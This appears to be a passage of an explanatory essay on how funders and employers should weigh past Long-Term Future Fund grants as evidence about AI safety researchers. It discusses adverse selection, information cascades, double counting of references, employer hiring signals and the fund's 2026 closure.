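| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

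48% of the grants, accounting for about 41% of the money, did at least as well as expected. Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40% and found it intuitively disappointing, but thought it might be about right for a fund that takes risks in the hope of a few great successes. Without the six grants that had very little information, 11 of 17 met or beat expectations. That probably overstates the success rate, because people with nothing to show are harder to find online. But when Sempere followed up on some of the grants with no visible results, a few turned out to have produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

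The categories are also hard to interpret. Sempere mainly asked whether a grant had achieved its stated purpose, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. A modest project could therefore beat expectations while an ambitious one that did more good fell short. The table also wouldn't show if nearly all the benefit had come from a single grant, which is a serious gap if the managers were betting on rare successes.

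Readers can't check most of the judgements, because Sempere kept the individual evaluations private to avoid hurting people who had taken reasonable risks. The two published examples were Robert Miles's videos about AI alignment, whose average views had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000, and a community centre in Moscow that had survived and moved online. Neither grant was for research. Sempere said in the comments that individuals with a research direction had mostly done visibly well, but that the sample contained only one upskilling grant. The sample therefore can't show how people fared after upskilling grants, the kind that leaves the least other evidence.

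Sempere also noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. A reader of the private version agreed and found few surprises in it. With so few grants, this is only suggestive, but it fits the advice to look at a grantee's earlier work first. The fund may have been good at choosing people with a track record, but that doesn't show it could tell which people without one would succeed.

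No later systematic review of the fund's grantees appears to have been published. In 2023 its managers said they were carrying out retrospective evaluations, including one of upskilling grants, and hoped outside groups would do most of this work. Their own quick checks suggested that upskilling grants were often useful, but they gave no figures. Giving What We Can evaluated the LTFF the same year and decided to rely on it, but its purpose was to choose which funds to recommend to donors. The payout report for 2023–24 gives outcomes for several grants, including Mukobi's and Clymer's, but Zhang chose these grants because they were interesting and showed the range of the fund's work.

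## How a later funder or employer should weigh the grant

### What funders do with each other's decisions

In September 2023, when the LTFF had more good applications than it could fund, Mckiev, a participant in Zhang's question session, asked it to publish the projects it would have funded with more money, along with their scores. Other platforms had gathered applications, but evaluating them was still hard, and Mckiev thought an LTFF endorsement would be "a strong signal" to potential funders. Mckiev was guessing how donors would respond to a scored endorsement of a live proposal, and such an endorsement is much more informative than an old grant on a CV.

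A grantmaker's account of his own habits is better evidence. Another participant asked whether the managers would take partial funding from Open Philanthropy as a strong signal of a project's value. Zhang said it didn't play a large part in his evaluations, with some exceptions. He spent less time checking for reputational risks if Open Philanthropy had already funded a project, because he thought it was reasonably good at avoiding them. In technical areas it knew well, such as biosecurity, he might ask its staff for a quick explanation of their decision, since they often knew important facts that he didn't. He expected to rely on its judgement less in future, because the LTFF was trying to become more independent.

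Zhang mainly used another funder's approval to save time on particular checks. A later funder could treat LTFF grants the same way. Someone who can't judge alignment research might reasonably trust an LTFF manager who did such research about whether an applicant's idea made sense in 2022. But that approval is little help in deciding whether the applicant can now run a team of five.

### Donors who guessed what the LTFF would do

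Some donors have relied on the LTFF's judgement without finding out what it was. Zhang, posting as Linch (2023), described them in August 2023 in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*. Adverse selection here means that projects still seeking money tend to include those that informed funders have already turned down. Zhang's examples came mostly from his work at the LTFF, and he altered or merged some to protect the applicants.

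In one case, several donors told a fund manager that they had funded projects because they were confident the LTFF would do so, only more slowly. The manager found that the LTFF had already rejected some of these projects. The manager also doubted that some of the others would meet the fund's bar. The donors had relied on a guess that they could have corrected by emailing the fund.

Copying a real approval can also mislead, because it can contribute to an information cascade, in which each decider copies earlier ones and many approvals rest on little independent evidence. Suppose one LTFF manager has a good call with an applicant and funds her for six months. A training programme then admits her partly because of the grant, and both approvals reassure a second funder, who also funds her. An employer who reads her CV sees three approvals, but they may all go back to that one call. Zhang argued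 for keeping reasons for rejection private partly because he worried that publishing them would start cascades, but public approvals could start them as well.

Michael Dickens, commenting on Zhang's post, suggested that people should defer to other evaluators more in fields where most of them investigate for themselves than in fields where most of them defer. He thought that most grantmakers in effective altruism might investigate for themselves, but that most venture capital investors defer, because they want to see that someone else has already invested. By that reasoning, the first approval on a CV usually deserves more weight than later ones.

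### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a first grant can reflect information that a later funder or employer already has. Turner's first grant, for example, depended partly on endorsements from other researchers. An employer who phoned those researchers and then treated the grant as further evidence in Turner's favour would count their opinions twice.

How much a grant adds to a mentor's reference depends on whether the two rest on the same evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one applicant in five is strong, and that strong applicants are three times as likely as the others to have an excellent reference. A funder who reads such a reference should raise their estimate of the chance that the applicant is strong from 20% to 43%. Suppose the applicant also has an LTFF grant, which strong applicants are about 2.7 times as likely to get. If the LTFF's manager relied on unrelated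 evidence, the estimate should rise again, to 67%. If the manager approved the application only because of the same reference, it should stay at 43%. Most real cases will fall in between.

A researcher who has read and understood an applicant's public posts learns little from the fact that an LTFF manager liked them. The manager's opinion is more useful to a donor who read the same posts but couldn't tell whether they were any good, because it gives the donor an expert judgment they lacked.

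### A first grant opens a record

Two of the rejected applications on Zhang's list came from people whom the LTFF had already paid to do research. One of them had produced no results, not even negative ones, and hadn't explained why. The other had produced results that the managers thought too mediocre to justify more money. Zhang called this "maybe the most common reason" on the list. (Across all applications, the usual reason for rejection was simply that the expected benefits didn't justify the cost.)

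A stranger usually can't tell whether a first grant ended this way, because the public database lists only what the fund paid for, not what it turned down. Someone whose only entry is a six-month stipend from 2022 may have asked for more money and been refused, or may have found a job. Zhang said that grantees could return money if their plans changed, for instance if they were hired while still studying, and that this sometimes happened.

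*Announcing Manival* (Nottingham, 2025) introduced an AI tool that searches the web for information about grant applicants and scores their projects. Austin Chen, who helps run the funding platform Manifund and worked on the tool, said in the comments that a user could set it to look for projects that Open Philanthropy had funded two years earlier but had now declined to fund. Such a rejection would be a useful warning, but funders rarely publish their rejections, so it is probably easier to ask the applicant.

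### When there is no grant

Dawn Drescher, a co-founder of the funding platform AI Safety Impact Markets, told Zhang that some funders assumed something was probably wrong with a project if it fell within the LTFF's remit and the LTFF hadn't funded it.

The lack of an LTFF grant is weak evidence against a candidate, because many people never applied. In Zhang's question session, Bergal similarly said she wouldn't conclude much from the lack of an Open Philanthropy grant, because its grantmakers were extremely short of time and few of the LTFF's better-rated applicants had applied there. The LTFF itself put good applications on hold in 2023 when it ran short of cash. Some people who seem to have no LTFF grant do have one, but asked for anonymity.

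A known rejection is stronger evidence, though still not very strong. Zhang told applicants that the fund's decisions were likely at least as noisy as those of colleges and employers, and that people still excited about their projects should carry on in their own time or look for money elsewhere. In one of his examples, he was looking into minor warning signs in an applicant's history when he learned that another grantmaker had funded the applicant, apparently without the same checks. He followed up later and was reasonably sure that none of his worries had come true.

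Another commenter, Niki Kotsenko, pointed out that a rejection is a strong negative signal if funders usually reject people because of who they are, but no signal if they usually reject them because the money has run out. Kotsenko asked how common each reason was, and nobody answered.

### How much adverse selection matters

Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on AI safety, thinks funders should take the problem very seriously. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (Stein-Perlman, 2026) explains it mainly as a winner's curse. If other funders could have paid for a project, a new funder's money makes a difference only when all of them chose not to, and they may have known something the new funder doesn't. Stein-Perlman recommends asking the grantmakers and experts who might know more, although they can't always explain their views because some of their reasons are secret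 or would take too long to share. Stein-Perlman also says that many of the post's points came from reasoning, not experience.

An earlier LTFF grant eases this worry somewhat, since at least one informed funder chose to fund the applicant. The worry returns if the LTFF later had the chance to fund them again and declined.

Chen was much less concerned. In a 2023 reply to Zhang, Chen thought funding projects for the long-term future was more like investing in very young start-ups than admitting a class to Harvard. A university suffers if it admits many weak students, but a start-up investor can afford 99 failures if the hundredth company is Facebook.

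Jeff Kaufman answered that a start-up investor can lose only the investment, whereas a bad grant can do harm. For example, a funder might pay for outreach by someone combative and unconvincing, or back someone with poor judgement about publishing dangerous information. Chen accepted that this could happen but thought the overall effect depended on the numbers. If one project in 100 does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do nothing, funding all of them gains 600 units. If two do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, funding all of them loses 1,000. Chen's intuition was that the best projects do far more good than the worst do harm, and that they often look unpromising at first. Manifold, a prediction-market company Chen knew well, had looked "pretty sketchy" when it applied for an early grant, and the start-up programme Y Combinator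 had turned it down.

Chen still held this view in June 2025, though without great confidence, and thought the losses from adverse selection were negligible compared with the benefits of growing the field. Trevor Levin, replying to Chen under Nottingham's post, agreed that adverse selection was a smaller problem than a shortage of good projects, but said donors should worry about it when the sum is large, the person or organisation has been around for a while, or the project is risky. Someone doing a single project can usually do little damage, and the big funders may never have heard of them, but both points are weaker for someone running an organisation.

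Levin's distinction is probably the right one for LTFF grantees. A funder considering $10,000 for a researcher's next experiment needn't investigate why the LTFF stopped paying. Stein-Perlman's similar rule is to fund every small opportunity that is in scope and seems great, provided it is hard to imagine regretting funding it much more than burning the money. If the same grantee wants $500,000 to start an institute, the funder should find out what the LTFF's managers thought of the earlier work.

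Stein-Perlman also argued that funders gain most by finding projects far above their bar. Moving $1 million from a project at the bar to one ten times as good creates $9 million of extra value, while moving it to one 1.5 times as good creates only $500,000. An LTFF approval is little help in finding projects far above the bar, because it shows that an applicant cleared the bar but not by how much.

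### Whether funders should compare notes

Two approvals from funders that talk to each other about applicants aren't fully independent, so a reader should give them somewhat less weight than two separate opinions. The blogger Scott Alexander asked Zhang why grantmakers didn't have a private channel for requesting opinions on a named person, and Zhang said that he and others were working on something like it. Parikh added that the LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had already shared information semi-systematically for about a year, although data protection made this hard for most applications.

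A commenter called Yellow objected that the reasons for not publishing negative judgements were also reasons for not spreading them privately. Yellow thought that funders should state serious misconduct openly but let each other make their own subjective judgements, and that someone who failed to deliver once on a small grant should be able to try again with another funder. A second commenter, weeatquince, was uneasy about grantmakers telling each other things they wouldn't tell the applicant.

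Zhang partly agreed. He thought that one funder shouldn't tell another that an application had missed its threshold, or that a grantee's publicly available work was poor, because the second funder could judge for itself. But he wanted funders to share their views of unpublished work, the results of inquiries into someone's character, and outside experts' opinions on fields that the second funder didn't know. This distinction is sensible because it gives the second funder evidence it lacks without repeating a verdict. It doesn't answer weeatquince's argument, since an applicant can't correct a mistake that nobody has told them about.

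Checking also takes time. Chen said Manifund had consulted other funders on about two of its first 20 or so grants, and thought it worthwhile mainly for grants above $50,000.

### What employers say they look for

There is much less evidence about employers. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS Research, the organisation behind the MATS programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. The hiring organisations had too few senior people to supervise newcomers, so they were very wary of hiring mistakes and wanted people who could work almost unaided. Their "dominant hiring signal" was direct experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague whose standards they knew. According to Teichman, this was much better evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references were of little use to them,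 because professors say all their students are brilliant.

An LTFF manager who read an application and had one call with the applicant hasn't worked with them, so Teichman would presumably rank the resulting grant with other credentials. A manager who followed the grantee's work for two years might make a good reference, but the employer would have to ask them.

Two other groups of employers gave similar answers. Barnes (2025) reported in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* that hiring managers surveyed by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours strongly advised candidates to publish their work to show they could do the job. In BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers wanted a strong track record, either from years of experience or a few impressive projects. BlueDot also wrote that employers regard its free 30-hour course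 as a strong signal of motivation.

None of these three accounts lists a grant among the things employers look for. They are short summaries, and employers might count a grant as part of a track record without naming it. MATS Research and BlueDot also run training programmes, so they had more reason to ask about training than about grants. Still, the claim that an LTFF grant impresses employers rests mostly on what grantmakers have said, while employers themselves emphasise the candidate's work and people who have seen the candidate doing it.

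Competition for jobs makes the grant matter less. *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, by someone who had run hiring rounds at Apollo Research, describes far more good applicants than positions, so employers could pick people who would contribute almost immediately. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026, and that many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Fellowship selection is also noisy, but a fellow usually leaves with a mentor whom an employer can call, which some grantees lack.

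### What to check

A funder or employer using an LTFF grant as evidence can work through the following questions, and can stop early if little is at stake.

1. When did the fund make the grant, and what was it for? The funding bar moved, and a grant for study mainly reflects what a manager thought of the applicant's promise at the time, so anything the applicant has done since is better evidence.
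2. Who evaluated it? Some of the older public reports name the manager and give reasons, including doubts. For later grants the grantee may remember who interviewed them.
3. What came of it? Some work is unpublished, so ask to see it. If there is nothing, ask why. A grantee may have had to stop because of a family tragedy, which is Zhang's example of something that funders should keep confidential.
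4. Did the grantee ask for more money, from the LTFF or anyone else? Weeatquince had been asked this before and had simply described the feedback. But the LTFF seldom gave detailed reasons, so an honest applicant may not know why it said no.
5. How much of this has the reader already counted? Leave out any reference or post that the LTFF also relied on, and any later approval that relied on the LTFF.

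Suppose an applicant received $30,000 in 2022 to spend six months learning interpretability and now wants $80,000 for a year of research. She has published two papers since the grant, and her referee is the researcher who recommended her to the LTFF. A funder who can judge the papers should decide mainly on those, and the grant will add almost no further evidence. A funder who can't judge them would do better to pay another researcher to read them than to rely on an opinion a fund manager formed before the papers were written.

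### After the closure

When retiring the LTFF name, Parikh argued that the fund's track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement. If that is true, an approval is about as good as the manager who gave it. The fund had many managers in nine years, so the name of the person who read the application is more informative than the fund's name.

Giving What We Can had relied on the LTFF since 2023 to help allocate its Risks and Resilience Fund. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, it said that it couldn't apply its evaluation of the LTFF to the successor fund, TAIF, which has a new team and an altered scope. It plans to evaluate TAIF in early 2027, when there should be grants to examine. It did not lose confidence in the LTFF's managers, and still planned to give the LTFF a share of the donations it received before October 2026. Someone with a TAIF grant therefore shouldn't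 rely on the LTFF's reputation, but the LTFF's closure is no reason to think less of a grant it made in 2022.

The LTFF has closed and can no longer renew grants, so if a grantee's stipend ended in late 2026 without a second one, that doesn't necessarily mean anyone was disappointed with the work. But other parts of the record will get harder to check as former managers move on and forget the details.

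Double counting is a problem again with Lightcone Commons. It imported almost all of the LTFF applications it had permission to import, and Habryka and Parikh both planned to take part in its first round. A researcher with an LTFF grant from 2025 and a Lightcone grant from 2026 may have impressed the same person twice. A later reader should ask which Lightcone Commons evaluators favoured the project. One commenter on the LTFF's closing announcement expected many recipients to be friends or former colleagues of the people allocating the money, because the field is so small.

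A TAIF grant is more likely to reflect an independent judgment. The LTFF's managers said they might pass promising applications to Lundin's team, including some they had decided not to fund. If TAIF funds one that the LTFF turned down, a reader can be fairly sure that TAIF's team didn't just copy the LTFF's decision.
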